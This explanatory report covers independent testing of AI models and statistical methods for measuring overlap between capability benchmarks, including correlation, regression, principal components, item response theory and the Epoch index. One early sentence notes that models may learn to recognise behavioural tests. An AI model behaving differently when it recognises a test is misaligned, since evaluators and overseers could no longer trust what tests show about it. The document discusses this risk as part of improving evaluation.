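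The comparison with cars has limits. A crash-test organisation can examine the same kind of car that customers buy, while a runner would have to show that the model it tested closely matched the released one. Models may also learn to recognise standard tests of behaviour, which could make those tests less informative.

A week is also too short for investigations like those the UK institute planned, which could last several weeks. Independent runners would therefore suit automated benchmarks best, and companies would still need evaluators such as METR to examine incidents and internal practices.

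Developers may also see little reason to give up control over their scores. According to the proposal, though, once one company submits to independent testing, it can advertise its openness, and competitors that refuse will look suspicious. Events after Amodei's pledge offer some support for this, since Altman publicly matched the pledge and OpenAI brought in evaluators two months later. But OpenAI's narrower terms suggest that such pressure may be better at getting companies to participate than at getting them to accept equal standards.

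### The case against a single coordinator

Some proposals would concentrate decisions about testing in one body, which could end up serving the industry it was supposed to check. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the consortium they propose might turn into a lobbying group if developers or evaluators gained too much power within it. They would put policymakers, academics and other experts on its governing body, but they expect it to be hard to recruit people whom AI companies can pay much more.

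A single coordinator could also lead every evaluator that followed its priorities to overlook the same risks it did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that evaluators with close ties to AI companies may give too little attention to risks such as concentrated economic and political power. A coordinator that recruited mainly from those evaluators might leave the same risks out of its priorities.

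Thurnherr raises a similar concern about government institutes. In a young field, several institutes should examine important results and methods for themselves, and too much sharing could lead them all to adopt the same approach. A strategy may also be harder to correct once several institutes have built their work around it.

An international body has to satisfy many members, and it could add a layer of communication without speeding up decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that a national consortium would be easier to set up and have stronger enforcement powers. National bodies could then cooperate, although companies might be drawn to the countries with the weakest rules.

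One organisation could oversee the quality of evaluations without taking charge of the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could withdraw accreditation from evaluators who did poor work, but each evaluator could still choose its own methods. Companies would find it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator, and a mistake in one evaluator's test wouldn't automatically appear in everyone else's. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, which would give the body more authority than an industry group but also expose it to political pressure.

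## How can one tell whether two benchmarks carry the same information?

A benchmark adds little information if scores on other benchmarks predict its results. Researchers check this using a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They can compare two columns, predict one column from all the others, or estimate how many independent patterns the table contains. The answer depends on the models in the table. Sha and Zhao (2026) point out in *BenchScope*, a study of redundancy in 22 benchmarks, that two highly correlated tests may measure the same ability or separate abilities that current models happen to develop together.

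### Rank correlation between two benchmarks

The simplest check is whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) compared 12 benchmarks of how well models understand physical space, an ability that robots need, using scores from 51 models. They took 405 scores from published reports and ran 159 missing tests themselves.

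The rank correlations between the 12 benchmarks averaged 0.49, and all were positive. Two pairs exceeded 0.8. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both contain questions about objects in a single image, correlated at 0.88. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which both require a model to point to a location, correlated at 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.93. Models averaged 42 on Where2Place and 30 on RefSpatial-Bench, but this difference in difficulty does not affect the rank correlation.

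In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reduce these comparisons to one number per benchmark, its average correlation with all the others. The average is convenient but can hide a near duplicate. For example, a benchmark that correlates at 0.9 with one test and 0 with another nearly duplicates the first, but its average is 0.45, the same as if it correlated at 0.45 with both.

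### Predicting one benchmark from all the others

A benchmark can be redundant even if no other single benchmark duplicates it, because several together may predict its scores. ERQA, which tests reasoning and planning for robots, isn't in either of the two closest pairs, but Navasardyan and Davtyan could predict 71% of the variation in its scores from the other 11 benchmarks.

One study predicted each model's ERQA score from its other scores, using a formula fitted to all the remaining models. It then calculated R² from the prediction errors.

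The formula was a ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a regression can give two nearly identical benchmarks huge weights that almost cancel out, which makes its predictions for new models unreliable.

Leaving the model being predicted out of the fit lowers R² substantially. For CV-Bench, an ordinary regression fitted and tested on the same 27 models gave an R² of 0.90, but the leave-one-out test gave only 0.61. With 11 predictors and 27 models, even random predictors would explain 11/26 of the variance in the ordinary regression on average, or about 42%.

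This method can also give a different result from rank correlation. EmbSpatial ranks models almost exactly as CV-Bench does, but its leave-one-out R² is only 0.46. Outliers may partly explain this. The lowest EmbSpatial score is nearly four standard deviations below the average, and a large error on one such model can lower R² considerably while barely affecting the rank correlation.

A low R² is weak evidence that a benchmark measures something new. RealWorldQA had the lowest R² in the set, 0.32. It may test an ability that the other benchmarks don't, or its scores may be noisy. Navasardyan and Davtyan say that separating these explanations would require repeated runs with varied prompts and random seeds, which developers rarely publish.

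### Principal components

Principal component analysis looks for the main patterns in the whole table. Suppose that tests A, B and C have standardised scores, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and these correlations:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The analysis replaces the three scores with three uncorrelated weighted combinations. The first is the one that varies most between models, among all combinations whose squared weights add up to 1. Each combination's variance is an eigenvalue of the table above.

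| Combination | Eigenvalue | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| (A + B)/√2 | (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9 | 63% |
| C | 1.0 | 33% |
| (A − B)/√2 | (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1 | 3% |

Tests A, B and C provide roughly two separate signals, because the difference between a model's scores on A and B adds very little once we know its combined score on A and B and its score on C.

Real tables rarely divide this neatly, so researchers need a rule for how many components to keep. One such rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep those with eigenvalues above 1. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used this rule and kept a single component for five well-known benchmarks. In the example above, the rule would also keep only one component. It would discard the component for C, whose eigenvalue is exactly 1, even though A and B contain no information about C.

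Parallel analysis is a better rule because it allows for chance. Researchers generate many random tables of the same size and keep only the components larger than, say, 95% of their random counterparts. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

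The result also depends on how researchers prepare the table of scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) standardised the columns of a 23 × 10 table covering 23 cybersecurity tasks and 10 models. One component explained 95% of the variance and was the only one to pass parallel analysis. If the columns were the models, as the table's dimensions suggest, standardising them left differences in task difficulty in place. The component could then largely reflect that all ten models scored low on the same tasks. To find out whether the tasks rank models alike, one has to subtract each task's average score first.

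Principal component analysis also treats noise as signal. Factor analysis instead splits each score into a part due to underlying abilities and a part due to measurement error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* favors factor analysis for identifying abilities, partly because components that include noise predict results on new tasks less well.

### Effective dimensionality

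Effective dimensionality turns the eigenvalues into one estimate of how many independent signals a set of scores carries. It equals the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For k standardised scores, the eigenvalues add up to k, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries in the correlation table. In the example, the squared entries are three 1s, two 0.81s and four 0s, which add up to 4.62. The effective dimensionality is therefore 3²/4.62, or about 1.95.

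The value is 1 if all the scores are perfectly correlated and k if none of them correlate. Values in between are only approximate counts of the signals. If A and B were identical, the tests would carry exactly two signals, but the formula would give 9/5 = 1.8 because one signal accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The formula also ignores the direction of a correlation. If A and B correlated at −0.9, so that models good at one were bad at the other, the result would be 1.95, the same as at +0.9.

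Sha and Zhao mostly apply the measure to tables that record whether each model passed each task. They subtract each task's average pass rate, which removes differences in difficulty, but they don't standardise the results. Tasks that about half the models pass therefore count for more than tasks that nearly all of them pass.

Even unrelated tasks correlate slightly by chance when the number of models is limited, so the observed value needs a baseline. For T tasks and N models with completely random results, Sha and Zhao estimate it as

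ED(null) = TN/(T + N).

With 3 tests and 20 models, the baseline expected by chance is 60/23, or about 2.6, so a value of 1.95 should be compared with 2.6 rather than 3. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 134 AI agents, the baseline is 105.7 and the observed value is 7.9, so the agents' results are far more alike from task to task than chance would produce.

To check the formula, Sha and Zhao also shuffled the results among models, which breaks any real connection between tasks, and recalculated the dimensionality. The formula's values were within 10% of these shuffled baselines on all 22 benchmarks.

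Effective dimensionality comes out too high when it is calculated from pass/fail data. Sha and Zhao simulated 100 models taking 500 tasks that depended on a known number of abilities, from 1 to 20. Effective dimensionality ranked the simulated tests by number of abilities almost correctly, but it overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. Parallel analysis was more accurate, though slower. Effective dimensionality is therefore useful for spotting redundant sets of tests and comparing similar ones, but not for determining how many abilities a benchmark measures.

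### Redundancy among questions

The same problem arises within a benchmark, where many questions may add little to the ranking. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, estimates how much each question contributes. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))),

where θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty and α is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones.

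A question provides α²P(1 − P) units of information about a model's ability, where α is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 50%, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit, while one with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25. It would take four of the weaker questions to match the stronger one. If the chance is 99%, even the stronger question provides only about 0.04 units.

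In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project, Ramprasath used this formula to pick 28 of 565 questions from MMLU. The ranking of 91 models on those questions correlated at 0.96 with their ranking on the full set, compared with 0.78 for random selections of the same size. The method failed on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the best 5% of questions reached only 0.42. Ramprasath suggests that BBQ's questions measure several separate biases, so no small subset can represent the rest.

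The MMLU result is probably too optimistic. Ramprasath chose the questions using the same models he then ranked, and some of his discrimination estimates exceeded 100, which suggests the formula was fitting quirks of those models. A small set of questions may also preserve the models' ranking without preserving their scores. Zhang and colleagues drew random questions from 18 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Half the questions were usually enough to reproduce the ranking with a correlation of 0.95, but predicting the scores equally well took more than 90% of the questions.

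### How noise and saturation hide overlap

Noise makes two tests look less alike than they are. The correlation we observe is roughly

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If two tests measure perfectly related constructs and each has a reliability of 0.8, their scores will correlate at only 0.8. Either test could explain 64% of the variation in the other, and someone might mistake the remaining 36% for new information.

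Researchers who know the reliabilities of two tests can correct the correlation between their scores for measurement error. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.6 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Even if the underlying abilities correlated perfectly, the scores would be expected to correlate at only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. Dividing 0.6 by 0.63 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.95 between the abilities. The correction depends heavily on the reliability estimates, but evaluators seldom report them.

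Noise also raises effective dimensionality. In the example with tests A, B and C, suppose the true correlation between A and B is 0.9 and each test has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation drops to 0.72, which raises the effective dimensionality from 1.95 to 9/4.04, or about 2.23, even though the tests measure the same abilities as before.

Saturation has a similar effect because it squeezes scores together while the noise remains. In the earlier example, a test's reliability fell from 0.84 to 0.36 when the scores moved closer together. Two equally noisy tests of the same ability would correlate at 0.84 among models with widely spread scores and at 0.36 among models with bunched scores. A researcher who studied only the second group could wrongly conclude that the tests had little in common.

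In unstandardised pass/fail data, saturation can instead lower effective dimensionality. Tasks that every model passes have no variance, so they drop out of the calculation. Sha and Zhao found that the dimensionality of SWE-bench Verified fell by 28% as agents improved, but the decline disappeared when they looked only at 70 tasks whose variance had stayed roughly the same. Much of the decline was probably a ceiling effect, so the agents' skills may not have become more alike.

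### How the choice of models changes the answer

Two benchmarks' scores can correlate positively in one group of models and negatively in another. Sha and Zhao compared MATH with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The scores correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 models with more detailed results.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes, but something else seems to matter more. After they controlled for size, the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset of 188 models and +0.32 among the 3,502 leaderboard models whose size they knew. The difference could arise because the subset included an unusually large share of well-known models. If a model tends to become well known for being good at either mathematics or reasoning, a list of well-known models will leave out many that are mediocre at both. Among the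 models that remain, those strong in one will tend to be weak in the other.

Estimates of redundancy can also depend on how strong the tested models are. Zhang and colleagues examined the categories of MMBench, a test of image understanding, separately for the 50 best and 50 worst models. Most pairs of categories correlated above 0.6 among the worst models, but correlations were noticeably lower among the best. They think that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong models already have the basic skills and differ more on complex tasks. Redundancy estimates based mainly on weak models may therefore mislead someone choosing between leading ones.

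Correlations between benchmarks are very uncertain when they are based on few models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. The paper accepted correlations based on as few as five models. With five models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 would run from about −0.87 to 0.89, so the two tests could rank models in nearly the same order or nearly the reverse order.

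A large set of models can also be less informative than it looks if many of them are closely related. Of the 51 models in the physical AI table, 11 belong to the InternVL series, and nine of those are different sizes of the same generation. Their scores on two benchmarks may rise together because larger versions do better at everything, so this pattern is weaker evidence of overlap than it would be among unrelated models.

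### Separating specific overlap from general capability

Two benchmarks can correlate without having anything in common beyond a general capability that helps with most tests. If we have a separate measure of this capability, G, we can calculate how closely A and B agree among models with the same level of it:

r(AB without G) = (r(AB) − r(AG) × r(BG)) / √((1 − r(AG)²)(1 − r(BG)²))

If benchmarks A and B each correlate at 0.8 with a measure of general capability and at 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for general capability is 0, which means general capability accounts for all of the correlation between them.

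Navasardyan and Davtyan did something similar with the physical AI benchmarks. They estimated general capability from nine other measures, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and removed the part of each physical score that it predicted. The average size of the correlations fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but individual pairs changed by very different amounts:

| Pair | Original correlation | After removing general capability |
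|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.00 | −0.36 |

Among models of similar general capability, the two closest pairs of benchmarks still agree strongly, so the benchmarks in each pair probably test the same specific skills. ERQA and EmbSpatial had agreed mainly because stronger models do better on both. Models of similar general capability that did better on VSI-Bench, which uses video, tended to do worse on BLINK, which uses several images, although the two benchmarks had looked unrelated before. Many models lacked some of the general scores, so the researchers estimated the missing ones. When they repeated the calculation with the 32 models that had at least four general scores, the correlation between VSI-Bench and BLINK was −0.43.

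Larger models usually score higher on nearly everything, so a component that looks like a shared ability may mostly track model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* addresses this with a "structured capabilities model", in which size helps to predict several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, determine the scores. The structured model predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than a method that extracted abilities with principal components. Outsiders can't easily apply it to closed models because developers often don't disclose their models' sizes.

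### Category averages and single questions

Averaging many questions can make separate categories look nearly identical. Suppose that any two questions in a benchmark correlate at only 0.1 and that two categories have 100 questions each. The category averages would then correlate at

100 × 0.1 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 0.92.

Each question is a very noisy measure, but averaging cancels most of the noise and leaves the small part that the questions share. This probably helps explain why Sha and Zhao found an effective dimensionality of 1.1 for MMLU-Pro's 14 subject averages but 6.8 for its individual questions.

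The difference can also go the other way. In a benchmark of how well models use software functions, the second-largest component explained 26% of the variance in category averages but only 5% of the variance in scores on individual questions. This may be because an analysis of averages gives a small, unusual category as much weight as a large one.

When a leaderboard publishes only category averages, analyzing those averages shows how redundant the published numbers are. Analyzing individual questions is better for deciding which questions to keep, if the analysis accounts for the much greater noise in single-question results.

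### Comparing benchmarks through ordinary text

Score correlations can also reflect how a test is built. Wu, Bao and colleagues compared 32 models on 89 tests in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Most of the tests were individual subjects from MMLU or tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Scores correlated more strongly when tests came from the same collection or used the same question format, even if their subjects differed. For example, scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark.

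Comparing the wording of the questions didn't help much, because similarity scores from a language model mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.4 whether or not two benchmarks covered the same subject.

Wu and colleagues therefore compared tests through ordinary writing. Low perplexity, which means that a model predicts a text well, suggests that it saw similar material in training. The team looked for words whose perplexity predicts how well a model does on a particular test:

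1. They took about 17 million words from websites, books, computer code and other sources, each with up to 30 words of preceding context, and measured every model's perplexity on each word.
2. For each test, they compared the models' perplexities on every word with their scores. They kept the words with the strongest relationships in either direction, about 1% at each end.
3. From these, they repeatedly added the word that most improved a prediction of the test scores, and stopped when the improvement no longer justified a more complex formula. This usually left about 30 words, which they call the test's signature.
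4. To compare two tests, they calculated each model's average perplexity on the two signatures, after adjusting for models that have high perplexity on everything. They then measured the rank correlation between the two sets of averages.

Two tests have similar signatures if the models that assign low probability to the words in one signature also tend to assign low probability to the words in the other. The two sets of words can be about different subjects, and neither has to be about the subject of its test. Signatures for knowledge tests often contained text about the relevant field, but those for logical reasoning tests usually had little visible connection to logic.

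The signatures distinguished kinds of tests that score correlations had not clearly separated. On average, they correlated at 0.285 between tests with the same purpose and 0.105 between tests with different purposes. Mathematics and logic correlated at 0.21, while coding correlated only weakly with most other skills. Whether two tests came from the same collection or used the same question format made no significant difference.

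Comparing scores and signatures can help researchers investigate why two benchmarks agree. If both correlate strongly across the two benchmarks, the tests probably draw on similar knowledge or skills. If only the scores do, the cause may be a shared format or broad differences between models. But someone who only wants to know whether a second test would change a ranking can rely on the score correlation, whatever its cause.

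The signatures are somewhat fragile, because choosing 30 words from millions to explain the scores of 32 models can easily produce coincidental matches. Wu and colleagues checked for this on 27 reasoning tasks by predicting the scores of models they had left out. The average error was 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.181 for guessing the average score. Errors were similar for two further models that the team hadn't used to build the signatures. When the team repeated the process with a different collection of text, the pattern of similarities between the tasks correlated at 0.895 with the original. These results suggest that the signatures reflect more than coincidence.

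In a less convincing check, Wu and colleagues used one task's signature to predict scores on a different task. The error was 0.223, worse than guessing the average. They conclude that each signature is specific to its task, but a formula overfitted to 32 models would also predict other tasks badly. Random noise in the signatures could also hide an effect of question format.

All 32 models were also fairly small and had open weights, ranging from versions of GPT-2 to a model with 27 billion weights, so the similarities may not hold for today's leading systems. The method would be hard to extend to closed models because it requires the probability a model assigns to each word of an outside text, which many companies don't provide.

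## How many distinct things do existing capability benchmarks measure?

Existing capability benchmarks separate models mainly along one dimension, and researchers disagree about how many smaller dimensions there are. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and found that the largest component explained 79% of the variation in scores. The table compares this figure with those for five other sets of scores.

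| Source | Models tested | Benchmarks | Share of variation on the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Shi and colleagues | 16 configurations | 54 | 67% |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 12 | 55% |

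A configuration is one model with a particular reasoning setting (in Zhu's data) or harness (in the data from Shi and colleagues), so the same model can appear several times. The studies also prepared their scores differently, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The 90% has the weakest support because it is based on so few models and benchmarks. The 55% comes from the tests of physical understanding. Two of these have only 100 and 150 questions, so noise may have lowered the figure.

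### Six leaderboard scores, about two signals

Open LLM Leaderboard v2 scored each model on six benchmarks: MATH, GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Sha and Zhao calculated an effective dimensionality of 1.7 for the six scores, compared with almost 6 for six unrelated scores. The effective dimensionality stayed between 1.5 and 2.2 in seven subsets of the models, such as the Qwen family or models of similar size.

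BBH and MMLU-Pro are close to interchangeable for ranking these models. Their rank correlation was 0.96 overall and at least 0.88 in every subset. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the largest change from removing any benchmark. IFEval is the hardest to replace because it correlates most weakly with the rest.

Removing MMLU-Pro still dropped the leaderboard's top model to fourth and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places, though 100 places is only about 2% of the list. Some of the movement comes from weighting. The full average counts whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro share twice, and removing MMLU-Pro reduces that to once, so the ranking can change even if MMLU-Pro adds no information.

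The choice of weights matters most at the top of the ranking. When Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights, the model that led with equal weights lost first place in 38% of them, and 23 models came first at least once. The equal-weights leader ranked only 441st on MATH, so the average would have been a poor guide for a buyer who mainly needs mathematics, even though one component explains three-quarters of the variation.

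Dimensionality also differs between weak and strong models, which the overall figure of 1.7 doesn't show. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and recalculated the dimensionality for groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 among fairly strong models, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers of the strongest models had different priorities, such as reasoning or following instructions. Noise is another possible reason, since it makes up more of the variation when models have similar abilities. Even the new leader after MMLU-Pro was removed, a variant of Qwen2.5-72B, is far behind today's best models.

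### Why categories are a poor guide

A benchmark's own list of categories says little about how many signals it carries. Sha and Zhao calculated the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks or collections of benchmarks. These are some of the results based on individual tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models or agents | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (complete) | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 |
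| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 134 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 52 | 6.2 |
| LiveBench | 494 | 195 | 5.9 |
| BFCL | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 |

BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao combined those with similar results into seven groups. Simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript fell into one group, with correlations of up to 0.84. BigCodeBench has a single category, practical coding, but has by far the highest dimensionality in the table.

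The figure of 28.9 greatly overstates the number of abilities that BigCodeBench measures, because pass/fail results inflate the statistic. Only eight components were larger than chance would produce. When Sha and Zhao repeatedly split the models into random halves, only the first component reliably appeared in both, with weaker support for a second. The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the values themselves, since it stayed the same when they compared six benchmarks using equal numbers of tasks and models.

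More varied subject matter doesn't seem to explain BigCodeBench's result. A hundred tasks that all used pandas, a library for handling data tables, had a dimensionality of about 18, compared with 19 for a hundred tasks from seven libraries. The features Sha and Zhao could measure, such as shared libraries and solution length, explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly tasks correlate. They attribute the rest to the tasks' logical structure, but some of it is surely noise.

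### Are 12 of Harbor's 54 benchmarks independent?

Shi and colleagues looked for independent benchmarks in the results of Harbor's large experiment, in which eight models each ran in two harnesses. They started with the benchmark that had the lowest average absolute correlation with the others, then repeatedly added the one whose strongest correlation with any benchmark already chosen was lowest. No two of the first 12 had a correlation as strong as 0.7. The thirteenth, SWE-bench Verified, reached 0.70 with one of those 12, and every other remaining benchmark correlated at least that strongly with one of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent information in all 54.

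They also hid half of each configuration's scores and predicted them from the other half. The typical error was 6.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.7 for guessing each benchmark's average. The table shows the 12 benchmarks in the order they were chosen. A dash in the last column means the benchmark was among neither the eight easiest nor the eight hardest to predict.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Strongest correlation with an earlier choice | Typical prediction error (points) |
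|---|---|---|---|
| CodePDE | 5 | – | 16.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 100 | 0.01 | – |
| IneqMath | 100 | 0.11 | 9.9 |
| BFCL | 123 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| ResearchCodeBench | 212 | 0.33 | 22.1 |
| FinanceAgent | 50 | 0.47 | 20.2 |
| SLDBench | 8 | 0.56 | – |
| StrongReject | 150 | 0.59 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning Gym | 576 | 0.61 | 4.2 |
| CyberGym | 10 | 0.66 | 10.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 181 | 0.67 | 16.8 |
| Omni-Math | 200 | 0.69 | – |

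The first choice, CodePDE, has only five tasks, on writing code to solve differential equations. Even with three attempts at each task, the score of a configuration with a 50% chance of passing would have a standard error of about 13 points. Noise that large could easily change the ranking and produce low correlations. SLDBench and CyberGym also have ten tasks or fewer. Because the selection method selects for low correlations, it tends to pick noisy benchmarks early.

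The correlations are also uncertain. If the 16 configurations were independent, a measured correlation of 0.7 could plausibly reflect a true one from about 0.3 to 0.9. They aren't independent, because each model appears twice, and with eight independent results the range would be roughly 0 to 0.94. A rerun with different models could therefore select a quite different dozen.

BFCL, StrongReject and Reasoning Gym are on the list of independent benchmarks, but they were among the eight easiest to predict. This can happen when scores are bunched together. The average on StrongReject, which tests whether models resist attempts to make them answer harmful questions, was 92%. A guess near 92% will usually be close even if the order of the models is mostly chance, so a small prediction error is weak evidence that a benchmark is redundant.

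The benchmarks most likely to measure something distinct have scores that are hard to predict, a fair number of tasks, and correlated results across those tasks. ResearchCodeBench, which tests models on writing code from research papers, meets all three conditions. One component explained 78% of the variation among its tasks, which would be unlikely if its scores were mostly noise. FinanceAgent, which tests models on questions about company filings, is similar at 70%. Neither result proves that the benchmark measures a separate ability, since a technical fault that affected some configurations on most tasks would produce a similar pattern.

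Some of the distinct information may come from the harnesses. The second-largest component across all 54 benchmarks explained 10% of the variation and completely separated runs in the developers' own harnesses from those in Terminus 2. Terminus 2 has no built-in tools for viewing images, which could affect results on LAB-Bench, whose questions are about scientific figures.

The number 12 could also be too low. A rank correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), so some benchmarks that Shi and colleagues count as redundant may still measure something distinct. Their analysis is good evidence that the 54 benchmarks measure far fewer than 54 distinct things, but much weaker evidence that the number is 12.

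### Two pairs of physical tests

Redundancy affects rankings when a suite tests one skill more often than others. For example, Google's report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 included four benchmarks that test pointing to a location. To measure the effect in their table of 12 physical AI benchmarks, Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each of the two closest pairs (Where2Place with RefSpatial-Bench, and EmbSpatial with CV-Bench) with its average and ranked the models again.

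Twenty-two of the 51 models moved by three or more places. Pointing's share of the average fell from two-twelfths to one-tenth, and GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim that the second ranking is the right one, because a robot maker might reasonably want pointing to count for more. But anyone who uses the original average gives pointing extra weight, probably without meaning to.

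The 12 benchmarks mostly reflect general capability. Across 32 models, the ranking on their largest component closely matched the ranking on the largest component of nine general tests, with a correlation of 0.95. Specialised training still seems to make a difference. In a ranking based on four of the benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Tencent model trained for physical tasks came sixth, one place above Gemini 3.0 Pro. Training on material that resembles the benchmarks could have the same effect, so this isn't conclusive evidence of a separate physical ability.

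Navasardyan and Davtyan chose those four by repeatedly adding the benchmark with the highest value of

U = g × (1 − R²).

Here g is the Gini coefficient, which measures the spread of the models' scores relative to their average, and R² is the share of a benchmark's variation explained by the benchmarks already chosen. RefSpatial-Bench had the highest g, 0.343, and was chosen first. Where2Place had the second-highest, 0.265, but MindCube, VSI-Bench and BLINK were chosen before it. By the fifth step, the chosen benchmarks explained 78.3% of Where2Place's variation, which reduced its value to 0.265 × 0.217, or about 0.058.

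The four benchmarks account for 78.5% of the total value of all 12 on this measure, but that doesn't mean they cover the same share of the abilities. The measure counts noise as new information, and it favours difficult benchmarks, because the same spread gives a larger Gini coefficient when the average is lower. Where2Place's scores vary more than RefSpatial-Bench's, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points against 18.1, but their average is higher.

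### Epoch's single scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This formula has the same form as the one for single questions in item response theory, but applies to a whole benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope means that scores rise faster as capability increases. On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2, their expected scores would be 23% and 88% if the slope were 3, and 40% and 66% if it were 1.

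The method can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

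The evidence for a general capability factor is how well the method's single number reproduces the scores, because the method assumes a single dimension and would produce one number regardless. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The capability estimates also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes at a given success rate.

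Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. METR's results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank the newer of those two higher. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month can't rely on this agreement.

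Two studies tried to remove the effect of either progress over time or model size. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusted an older leaderboard's scores for model size. Zhu reports that this reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor therefore remains among models of similar age or size, but it is smaller than the unadjusted figures suggest.

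A single overall capability score predicts results on some benchmarks poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic focused more on coding and Google DeepMind more on images.

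Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its overall score would suggest. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low overall score even if it is excellent in its own field.

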